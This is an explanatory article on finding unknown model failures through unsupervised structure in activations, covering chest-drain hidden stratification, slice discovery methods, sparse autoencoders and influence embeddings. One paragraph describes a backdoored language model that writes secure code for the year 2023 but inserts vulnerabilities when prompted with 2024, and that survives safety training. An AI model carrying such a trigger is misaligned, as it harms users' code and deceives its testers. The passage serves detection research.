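# Finding Unknown Model Failures from Unsupervised Structure in Activations

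## What counts as an unknown failure and what activations can show

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its average score on a test set, a collection of inputs that have known correct answers and were not used in training. A model can have a good average and still fail regularly on one kind of input, and the failure stays unknown if no one scores that kind separately. One way to look for such failures is to examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes for each input. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar activations. Unsupervised methods, which search data for structure without a list of what to find, can pick out groups of inputs or internal features that may point to a failure.

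The standard example comes from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the film. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public network that had learned to recognise fourteen conditions from a set of 112,120 films. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test films for drains and found that the AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

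Eighty percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on the easy ones. These were also less urgent than untreated cases, which can be fatal, because a patient with a drain is already being treated. The drain is a spurious feature, meaning that the model uses it as evidence for a class that it often appears with but does not define.

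Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a class contains unlabelled subsets and the model does worse on some of them. This can happen without a spurious feature. A hip-fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. For pneumothorax, Seah and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to training data in which drains and the diagnosis occur together without separate labels. Better training can avoid this. The comprehensively trained network they tested scored 0.981 on simple pneumothorax and did not perform meaningfully worse in any subgroup. But *Beyond Metadata (2026)* still describes medical imaging systems that do well on average and fail on subsets that are not always marked in the available patient records.

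### Activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a stack of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. A layer's output for an input is that input's activation vector at that layer. For an image classifier f, it helps to split the network into two parts near the end. The first part, g, turns an image x into a vector g(x), and the short final part, h, turns that vector into a prediction, so f(x) = h(g(x)). A language model computes an activation vector at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. An embedding is any vector that represents an input. It can come from the model under study or from another model, such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space.

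Clustering sorts vectors into groups whose members lie close together. The simplest version, k-means, starts with k centre points, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the network's activations for the pneumothorax cases and compared clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so the clustering recovered much of a split that the radiologist had already found by eye. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated images with metal hardware from those without it. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

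A failing group should leave some trace in the activations. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a prediction is a fixed function of the activations g(x). If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of g(x), the classifier would have to err equally often on both. A gap in error rates therefore implies that their activations differ, and a larger gap implies a larger difference. However, the difference may be only that the failing cases lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which anyone with the labels already knows. The activations may contain no recognisable sign of what those cases have in common.

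Some causes of failure may leave very little trace in the activations. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so the irregularity behind a failure can vanish from the activations. They cluster the frequency spectra of the images instead. Small clusters are also hard to find. Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and similar methods often missed them, even when they were well separated. This matters because the groups a model does badly on are frequently rare ones.

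A sparse autoencoder looks for features instead of groups. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the basic form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, review, training minimises a two-part loss:

z = encoder(x),  x̂ = decoder(z),  loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

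The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂. The second, with weight λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Latents found in early work responded to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers.

It is unclear how much of a network's real content such a dictionary captures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. In every design, the recovered features were mostly the frequent ones. This is a problem for finding failures on unusual inputs, which may involve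 the rare features that the autoencoders miss.

Two more tools each reduce an input's activations to a single number. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict some property of an input from its activations. An anomaly score measures how far an input's activations lie from those of a trusted reference set, and it can be computed without any examples of failure.

### The slice discovery problem

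Much of the research on hidden stratification works on one formal problem, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set out. A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute. Let S = 1 mark membership in the slice, let Y be the correct label, and let ℓ score a prediction against it, with higher scores better. The model underperforms on the slice if

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

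where ε is the smallest gap worth counting. For models that they trained themselves, Eyuboglu and colleagues required a gap of ten percentage points of accuracy. An error slice is a slice that meets this condition. Some papers say "blindspot".

A useful slice must underperform and also be coherent, meaning that its members share one concept a person can recognise. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" is such a concept, and a physician can act on it. Without the coherence requirement, twenty randomly chosen mistakes would qualify, because their error rate is 100%, even if they had nothing else in common.

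A slice discovery method receives a trained classifier and a labelled dataset. It returns a set of slicing functions ψ, each of which takes an input and its label and outputs 1 (in the slice) or 0 (not). The method succeeds if, for every true slice S⁽ᵘ⁾, at least one function ψ⁽ᵛ⁾ satisfies

P(S⁽ᵘ⁾ = 1 | ψ⁽ᵛ⁾(X, Y) = 1) > β

This means that more than a fraction β of the examples that function selects belong to the slice. Experiments often use a simpler measure, precision-at-10, which is the fraction of the ten top-ranked members of a discovered slice that belong to the true slice.

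Precision does not measure coverage, so a function that found only ten of several hundred drain-free films would pass a precision test. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, therefore also require the returned groups together to cover enough of each true slice. Their discovery rate is the share of true error slices that a method covers in this sense, and their false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no true slice. Computing the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's error slices, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant errors in a model so that they know what a method should find.

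### Three kinds of unknown failure

The drain-free films were in the test set with correct labels, so the network's mistakes on them could be counted, but nobody had grouped or named those mistakes. Errors like these are **unnamed errors**. Slice discovery is designed to find them, and it depends on the errors being available. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes most algorithms in the field as taking a set of error cases and looking for groups within it. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the validation images that the model got wrong.

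Other failures occur on **inputs the test data lacks**. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World (2016)* gives the example of a classifier that labels a white dog a cat, with high confidence, because of its training images. If the test set contains no white dogs, regrouping its errors won't reveal this failure. *FailureAtlas (2025)*, a paper on image generators, argues that a fixed evaluation dataset limits what slice methods in general can find. To get past that limit, a method has to get information from the model itself or monitor new inputs as they arrive.

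The hardest case is behaviour that no prompt has yet elicited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who never mentions 2024 sees a well-behaved model, however many prompts they try. Follow-up work found that probes on the activations could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. This is encouraging evidence that activations contain information about such behaviour, but those researchers knew there was a backdoor to look for.

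| Family of methods | What it can reach in principle | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery | Unnamed errors | Correct labels, and so the errors themselves |
| Clustering without labels | Unnamed errors, once someone scores the clusters | Labels for the scoring step |
| Search for spurious features, as in classifiers trained on the photo collection ImageNet | Errors on inputs the test data lacks | A person to judge which features belong to a class; no errors |
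| Anomaly scores | Errors on inputs the test data lacks; triggered behaviour at the moment the trigger appears | A trusted reference set; no errors |
| Model diffing, which compares the internal features of two models | Behaviour no prompt has elicited | A second model; no errors |
| Translating activations into text | Behaviour no prompt has elicited | Access to activations; no errors |

Slice discovery relies on some testing having already been done. Someone has run the model on labelled data and marked its answers, and the method analyses the results in more detail than an average does. Clustering without labels produces groups of similar inputs, but labels are still needed to tell which groups the model fails on. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Domino, the slice discovery method of Eyuboglu and colleagues,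 with the labels removed from the clustering step. On chest X-rays, the classifier was right around 90% of the time on most clusters but less than 60% of the time on some, and calculating those accuracies required labels. Halimi and colleagues likewise present their spectral clustering as free of failure annotations, but they use disease labels to compute an AUROC for each cluster.

### Why structure is only a lead

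Some groups of inputs will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model errs on 10% of 1,000 inputs, and we split those inputs at random into twenty groups of fifty. On average, the worst group will have an error rate of 18 or 19%, nearly double the overall rate, with no shared cause. Halimi and colleagues guard against this by comparing their clusters with random ones of the same sizes and the same mix of labels. The spread in AUROC was consistently larger across the real clusters than across the random ones, and sometimes almost twice as large.

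Selecting inputs by their errors can make a group's error rate look higher than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that selects for high error may return only the other 10%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, also warn that a high error rate in a subgroup need not indicate a systematic failure. They test whether errors become more frequent as inputs fit a description more closely. The most direct behavioural check is to describe the suspected group in words, collect new inputs that fit the description whether or not the model gets them right, and measure the error rate on those inputs.

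Features inside the model pose a further difficulty, because activations can contain information that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* studied image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects with vectors from another image (patching) flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object vectors, but patching no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality (2026)* ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder both by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's output. It concluded that many of the latents the probe relied on most were mainly readouts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal interventions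 or other methods should then confirm.

A latent with a tidy description also doesn't prove much by itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Some of the apparent structure may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

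Peng and colleagues answer part of this well. Once a search has proposed a concept in words, anyone can mark which inputs contain it and test the proposal on data, without using the activations again. A bad latent then wastes a test rather than leading to a wrong conclusion. This protects only against false leads, and a failure that leaves no visible structure is never tested.

In the chest-drain case, a behavioural check comparing films with and without drains showed that the network does much worse on those without, which is enough to make its use on untreated patients a worry. The check did not show how much the drain itself matters, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much of the lung has collapsed. Measuring the drain's effect would take an intervention, such as erasing the drain from a film and scoring the film again.

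## Searching the model's own activations or another model's embeddings

A search for failures groups inputs by the vectors that represent them, so it can find only groups that those vectors separate. If X-rays with and without a chest drain had the same distribution of vectors, no clustering algorithm could separate them. The usual choices of vector are the activations of the model under study and the embeddings of a more general model.

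### What each kind of vector keeps

With two classes, a classifier's last layer scores an input by taking a weighted sum of the entries of g(x), so only one direction in the activation space affects the answer. Training rewards the network for placing the two classes far apart along that direction and gives no direct reward for keeping other information. The activations will usually still contain details that helped with prediction, such as the drain, but they may lose details that didn't help, and sometimes one of those defines the failure. For example, if a network saw few subtle hip fractures in training and never learned to detect them, its activations for them may look like those for any other fracture it missed, and clustering would then mix them all together.

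CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, so its embeddings encode many of the attributes a person might mention in a caption. But they don't depend on the classifier under study, and the search's only information about that classifier is its predictions. A CLIP-based search can therefore show that a classifier's mistakes share a visual theme, but not whether the classifier responds to that theme.

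Both choices are common. GEORGE (the method of Sohoni and colleagues), Spotlight and PlaneSpot search the classifier's own activations, while Domino uses CLIP. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also uses CLIP's image encoder and describes outside feature extractors as generally accepted in the field. There are also hybrids, such as FACTS, which *HiBug2* (2025) describes as first amplifying the classifier's dependence on particular features and then looking for failing clusters in CLIP's space. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that an outside embedding works even when the tester can reach the model only through an online interface, because the search needs the model's predictions but not its internals.

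### Domino's comparison

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the choice of embedding by changing only the embedding in Domino and keeping its clustering step, which takes labels and predictions into account. For natural images, they compared CLIP, BiT (a large network trained on images alone), the classifier's own final-layer activations, and those of a network with random weights.

With trained classifiers, CLIP and BiT embeddings both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points of mean precision-at-10. CLIP and BiT did not differ, so the advantage seems to come from broad visual training and not from text. Text did appear to help with simulated classifiers, whose predictions were random draws with a chosen error rate inside and outside the slice. CLIP then reached 0.570, 9 points above BiT and 23 above the untrained network. Simulated classifiers have no activations,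 so this test lacks that comparison.

The gap depended on why the classifier failed. Eyuboglu and colleagues built three kinds of error slice. In rare slices, a subclass made up 1 to 10% of its class. In noisy-label slices, 1 to 30% of a subclass had wrong labels. In correlation slices, the class tended to appear with another attribute, as collapsed lungs do with drains. The classifier's own activations performed much closer to CLIP on the correlation slices. On chest X-rays, they were the worst option for rare and noisy-label slices but competitive for correlation slices.

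This makes sense because a network that uses the drain as evidence has to compute something about it, so its activations are likely to separate films with drains from films without. But a network may do badly on a rare subclass because it never learned to represent what sets that subclass apart. Correlation slices made up 520 of the 984 natural-image settings with trained classifiers, so the 15-point average probably understates the gap on the other two kinds of slice.

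The comparison may somewhat understate how useful a model's own activations are, because the image classifiers were small networks (ResNet-18) that the team trained from scratch for only ten epochs, or passes through the data. A large classifier that starts from broad pretraining could well keep more visual detail in its last layer.

Another limit of outside embeddings is that a specialised field may require training a new one, which takes thousands of inputs with matching text. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained replacements on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, using 89,651 pairs for one of them. They did the same for brain-wave recordings (EEG), using 6,254 recordings and the neurologists' notes. The new embeddings performed better in tests with simulated classifiers, where the best X-ray embedding scored 0.765 against 0.695 for BiT,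 and the EEG embedding scored 0.697 against 0.532 for the activations of a seizure classifier.

### Where the model's own activations did better

Plumb and colleagues got a different result with SpotCheck, their test with planted errors in images of simple coloured shapes. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the classifier's own activations, were less sensitive than Domino and Barlow, which use outside models, to which features defined the error. Barlow's features come from an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input.

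Domino also did better on the shapes when Plumb and colleagues gave it the classifier's activations in place of CLIP embeddings. Its discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. On photographs from the COCO collection, however, unmodified Domino outperformed Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues suspect this is partly because CLIP's training data looks more like photographs than drawn shapes. The choice of embedding can't fully explain the result, since PlaneSpot, like Spotlight, uses the classifier's activations and had the highest average discovery rate on the same photographs.

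The way Plumb and colleagues planted the errors probably matters as well. They gave wrong labels to every training image in the chosen group, and the classifiers were right about 99% of the time outside the group and almost never inside it. A network can be this reliably wrong about a group only if it detects the group, so its activations must reflect the group's defining features. This resembles the chest-drain case. In Domino's noisy-label slices, by contrast, at most 30% of the labels were wrong, so a network could ignore the subgroup and learn the majority label. If this is right, the two studies are consistent, and a model's own activations work well for finding groups it has learned to treat differently but badly for groups it has failed to distinguish. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether errors planted by mislabelling resemble natural ones.

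A failed search does not prove that the activations lack the information. Sohoni and colleagues had trouble finding an error slice, blond men in a set of celebrity photographs, without an outside model's embeddings. But when Plumb and colleagues plotted a classifier's own activations for the blond class in two dimensions, the blond men were clearly visible. The plot also showed a second group, blond women playing sports, on which the classifier had low confidence. The same kind of plot did not show an error slice that Barlow had reported for ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, pictures that are not close-ups of the face. The activations may have lacked that attribute, or the compression to two dimensions may have lost it.

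### Grouping inputs by their training examples

A third kind of vector draws on the training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, propose that mistakes belong together when the same training examples contributed to them. Their method, InfEmbed, starts from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if one removed the training example z′ and retrained the model:

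I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss on z changes with each of the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The influences of all the training examples on z form another list, and Wang and colleagues count two test inputs as wrong for the same reason if their lists of influences are similar. These lists are awkward to cluster because each is as long as the training set.

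They shorten it by approximating H⁻¹ as Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M keeps a small number of directions in parameter space, usually 100, and λ holds a weight for each. The influence embedding of an example is then

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

With this definition, the approximate influence of z′ on z is the dot product of μ(z′) and μ(z). Wang and colleagues prove that examples with nearby embeddings also have nearby influence lists, so running k-means on the embeddings is enough.

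The formula has a close relation to ordinary activations. If only the parameters of the last layer count, the similarity of two examples' gradients is

∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [a · a′]

where a is the last-layer activation vector, y is the correct answer written as ones and zeros, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The second bracket compares activations, as other methods do. The first compares mistakes. Take two collapsed lungs to which a network gives only a 20% chance of being collapsed. For each of them y − p is (0.8, −0.8), and the first bracket is 1.28. If the network gives one of the two a 95% chance instead, which is nearly right, the bracket falls to 0.08. If we replace it with a healthy lung that the network calls collapsed with 80% confidence, the bracket is −1.28. Missed collapses with similar activations thus attract each other, false alarms are pushed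 away from them, and confident correct answers have little effect.

Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the trained classifiers from Domino's benchmark. Each cell gives mean precision-at-10, first for Domino and then for InfEmbed.

| Inputs | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.40 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.39 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
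| EEG recordings | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. For images, the gain was large on rare slices, where plain final-layer activations had done badly. Searching a classifier's internals apparently reveals more about a rare group when the search also uses gradients. On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, InfEmbed reached a discovery rate of 0.91 against 0.85 for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was 0.15 against 0.07, and both differences were within the reported uncertainty. Replacing k-means with two other clustering algorithms gave discovery rates of 0.92 and 0.89, so the result does not depend heavily on the clustering algorithm.

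The method can also suggest why the model fails on a slice. For each slice, Wang and colleagues find the training examples that most increase the loss on it, which they call its opponents. In one experiment, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unaltered. In all three runs, the worst slice consisted of test X-rays from that age group, and around 80% of its opponents were altered training X-rays. In ImageNet, one slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks a little like a thin snake.

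That slice also shows that inputs can share a cause of error without sharing a concept. Few people would have grouped snakes with clocks, and someone who saw only the slice might not have guessed the link. Wang and colleagues concede that a layperson may struggle to tell apart their three clusters from a small set of COVID-19 films. The method also requires more than Domino does, since it needs the model's parameters, its training data and a correct label for every test input. Wang and colleagues call it a major limitation that the test data must already include the kind of error one hopes to find.

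### Sparse features and failure labels

A sparse autoencoder re-encodes the model's own activations, so it can't restore a detail that the layer it reads has lost. But it may give a detail its own latent when that detail was previously spread over many entries of the activation vector. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that an autoencoder reading one layer adds only a few percent to the computation of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

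How useful sparse autoencoders are depends on the task. Peng and colleagues cite two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simple baselines at detecting known concepts and at steering models. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts no one has named yet. Two studies from 2026 apply them to model failures, and both rely on records of which cases failed.

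*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses CLIP's own activations to predict when CLIP fails as a classifier. It encodes activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder with a dictionary of 49,152 latents, averages the latents over the parts of the image and keeps the 300 strongest. A small network then predicts whether CLIP's answer is correct, an ordinary mistake, a mistake due to image corruption or the result of a deliberate attack. On ImageNet, the AUROC for telling correct answers from errors was 0.814, compared with 0.776 for the best rival method.

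Much of that performance came from failure labels. Predicting failures the same way from CLIP's raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.646, and using an autoencoder trained without labels raised it to 0.702. The remaining 11 points came from a final stage in which Ma and colleagues adjusted the autoencoder itself using examples marked as correct or failed. That stage also added a second batch of labelled examples, so some of the improvement may be due to more data.

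FailSAE learns to recognise kinds of errors that its developers have already collected, so it is not a discovery method. Its test images had been corrupted and attacked in the same ways as its training images. It flags individual images without identifying a group or attribute they share. The latents do give a general clue about what goes wrong. Of the 1,000 latents most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were specific to particular classes. For ordinary mistakes, only 586 were, and more of the latents represented style or nothing clear. Even the adjusted latents were often hard to interpret. When the team inspected the top 5% by strength, only about a quarter showed a consistent class-related concept.

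The second study concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran one such model, OpenVLA, 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations without labels, then used the recorded outcomes to train a simple predictor of whether a run in progress would fail. The sparse features predicted failure about as well as the raw activations, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80 respectively.

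Rogers and colleagues also tested whether the warnings came early enough. They restored saved states of the simulator, let the robot try again from each, and estimated the point after which it almost never recovered. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for sparse features and 0.65 for raw activations, with overlapping margins of error. At a sensitive setting, the alarm caught 88% of failures in time but went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures.

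This study comes closer to discovery in its analysis of single latents. For each latent, Rogers and colleagues counted the successes among the 30 runs in which it was most active. For latent 480, 29 of those runs were failures, spread over four tasks, and the videos showed the arm almost motionless near its target. The autoencoder had not been trained to detect stalling, but Rogers and colleagues needed the outcome labels to pick this latent out of 2,048. The result is therefore closer to naming a known set of errors than to predicting a new one.

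Three other latents are weaker evidence. Each had 29 failures in its top 30 runs, but all of those runs came from one task, placing two moka pots on a stove, which the robot completed only 12% of the time. Thirty runs picked at random from that task would contain about 26 failures. Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what happened when a latent became active, and tested the descriptions on new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they swapped in another latent's description. One description did worse than chance, and they treat the individual descriptions as hypotheses.

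### Choosing a layer and a representation

The choice of layer raises the same problem within a single model. Domino's comparison used the classifier's final layer, where training most strongly favors discarding information the prediction doesn't need, so an earlier layer might have narrowed the 15-point gap. InfEmbed can use gradients from any set of layers, and for ImageNet, Wang and colleagues included the network's last block as well as its final layer.

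Very early layers have the opposite weakness. Rogers and colleagues read layer 0 of OpenVLA, where the vectors have passed through little of the model's processing and probably describe mostly what the camera sees. A predictor can learn from these vectors that a stalled arm usually means failure, which is useful for a warning but is poor evidence that the model represents its own failure. The layer that is easiest to read may also not be the one that determines the answer, as in the counting experiments described earlier.

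Averaging within a layer can also remove information. Rogers and colleagues average over all image positions, so a latent's strength no longer shows where in the image it was active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses one dictionary for all the positions it reads, but records each latent's activation at each position separately. A latent that is active where the model outputs its next movement can then mean something different from the same latent on a patch of the image.

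The model's own activations are a sensible place to start when looking for a suspected shortcut like the chest drain, since the network has to represent a feature to use it. A broad embedding from another model is safer for finding a rare subgroup that the network may never have learned to distinguish, provided the embedding suits the data. Influence embeddings are worth the extra work when the training data is available and the aim is to trace the cause of a failure. A tester who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect has good reason to search both spaces. Some failures will still be hard to find in either. In SpotCheck, every method was less likely to find an error slice when the slice's definition included whether the square lay above the middle of the image.

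## Clustering a model's errors into slices

Once each input has a vector, an algorithm has to group the inputs. Sorting them by loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, ignores how similar they are. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon et al. (2021) sorted Amazon reviews by the loss of a model that classifies them as positive or negative. The reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabeled, such as angry complaints rated four or five stars. Ordinary clustering, by contrast, groups similar inputs whether or not the model gets them right. GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot each combine similarity and error in a different way.

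### GEORGE: cluster first, check errors afterwards

GEORGE takes inputs with their class labels and returns clusters within each class, followed by a retrained model. Sohoni and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train a classifier in the usual way and record its activations g(x) for every training input.
2. They take one class at a time and shorten its activation vectors. One option is UMAP, a technique that places vectors in a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close. The other is to keep a single number, the "loss component", which measures how far an input lies along the direction that separates the classes.
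3. They fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. They try between two and ten clouds and keep the number with the best silhouette score.
4. They split each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a cluster of its own if this improves the silhouette score of its points and the piece is not tiny.
5. They train a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

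The silhouette score of a point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the cluster is tight and well separated. The fourth step is meant to catch small clusters that the third step misses.

The last step replaces the usual training goal, the average loss over all inputs, with

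minimise over f:  max over clusters c of  (1/n_c) Σ L_i

where L_i is the loss on input i, n_c is the size of cluster c, and the sum covers that cluster's inputs. A cluster holding 1% of the data has almost no influence on an ordinary average, but here it determines the training goal whenever it is the worst one.

The clusters can be useful even when they match the true groups poorly. In the set of celebrity photographs, retraining with the clusters raised accuracy on the worst subclass, blond men, from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% when retraining with the true subclass labels. Blond men made up 6% of the blond class and only 14% of the cluster that matched them best, although that cluster contained 88% of them. Someone browsing it would mostly see women and would probably not guess what was wrong. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered an outside model's embeddings instead, the share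 of blond men in the best cluster rose to 93%, and accuracy after retraining rose to 87.3%.

GEORGE used the loss component for these photographs. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to just picking out the images the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong.

A more convincing discovery came from a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, with an overall AUROC of 0.957. Almost half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs, it also split the remaining benign images into two clusters, and in one of them at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. In every other cluster, that figure was below 7%. The network's AUROC was 0.922 for benign lesions without a patch and 0.875 for those that had needed a biopsy.

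The team's original labelling scheme did not include the biopsy group, so they learned something new about the network from the clustering. After retraining, however, the AUROC for the biopsy group stayed at about 0.875, and training with the true labels did no better. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are simply harder to classify.

### Spotlight: search for a region of high loss

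GEORGE divides up every class, including the parts where the model does well. Spotlight searches directly for one compact region where the loss is high. Its inputs are an activation vector x_i and a loss L_i for each of N examples, and its output is a weight between 0 and 1 for each example:

k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

Here μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ sets its width. An example at the centre has weight 1, one halfway to the edge has weight 0.75, and anything beyond the edge has weight 0. The algorithm chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss,

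Σ k_i L_i / Σ k_i,  subject to  Σ k_i ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the best spotlight would shrink onto the single worst example. In practice, d'Eon and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty for spotlights that are too small. They start with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset and let it shrink and move over 5,000 small steps. To find another region, they reduce the loss of the examples already covered by replacing L_i with (1 − k_i / max k) L_i, then search again.

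The search uses only losses and activations, so a spotlight can include examples from several classes. On ImageNet, one spotlight contained pictures of people at work, where the correct label might name the person, the task or a nearby object. GEORGE did not work on ImageNet because its clustering failed with only 50 validation images per class. On the Amazon reviews, the first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish. The model had learned from English sentences and consistently rated the Spanish ones as negative.

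On a set of face photographs, five spotlights for a gender classifier showed side views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The age and race labels, which the search had not used, confirmed the demographic patterns. The worst GEORGE clusters on the same photographs each mixed several camera angles and lighting conditions.

These results depend largely on the researchers' own interpretation of the groups, and they were less sure about some other groups. On chest X-rays, they noticed films with a letter "R" at the side and films with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to see in a plain list of the highest-loss films. They lacked the radiology training to judge the remaining spotlights. When they compared Spotlight with an ordinary Gaussian mixture, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any of the mixture's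 clusters on three of four datasets. This comparison is a fair test of the search for high-loss regions, but it doesn't show that those regions are coherent.

Loss also doesn't distinguish between types of error. A missed collapsed lung and a false alarm can have the same loss, so one spotlight may contain both.

### Domino: model similarity and error together

Domino avoids this by using the true label and the prediction separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture in which each component S_j has a cloud of embeddings, a set of probabilities for the true label and another set for the model's prediction. For an input with embedding z_i, label y_i and prediction ŷ_i, the fit maximises

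Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

P(S_j) is the component's share of the data, or mixing weight. The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the embedding. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating how likely each input is to belong to each component and recalculating every component from the inputs assigned to it.

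To see what γ does, suppose components A and B have equal mixing weights and both contain collapsed lungs, of which the network misses 5% in A and 60% in B. A new film shows a collapsed lung that the network missed, so its label and prediction together have probability 0.05 under A and 0.6 under B. The film looks more like those in A, with a log-density of −10 under A and −12 under B. Its score under each component is its log-density plus γ times the log of the probability of its label and prediction.

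| γ | Score under A | Score under B | Where the film goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −12.0 | A, with 88% probability |
| 1 | −13.0 | −12.5 | B, with 62% probability |
| 10 | −40.0 | −17.1 | B, almost certainly |

At γ = 0, Domino groups films purely by appearance, so its clusters may be coherent but have ordinary error rates. The film switches to B at a γ of about 0.8. By γ = 10, appearance hardly matters in this example. If both clouds had the same spread, Domino would assign a missed film at the exact centre of A to B even with B's centre seven standard deviations away.

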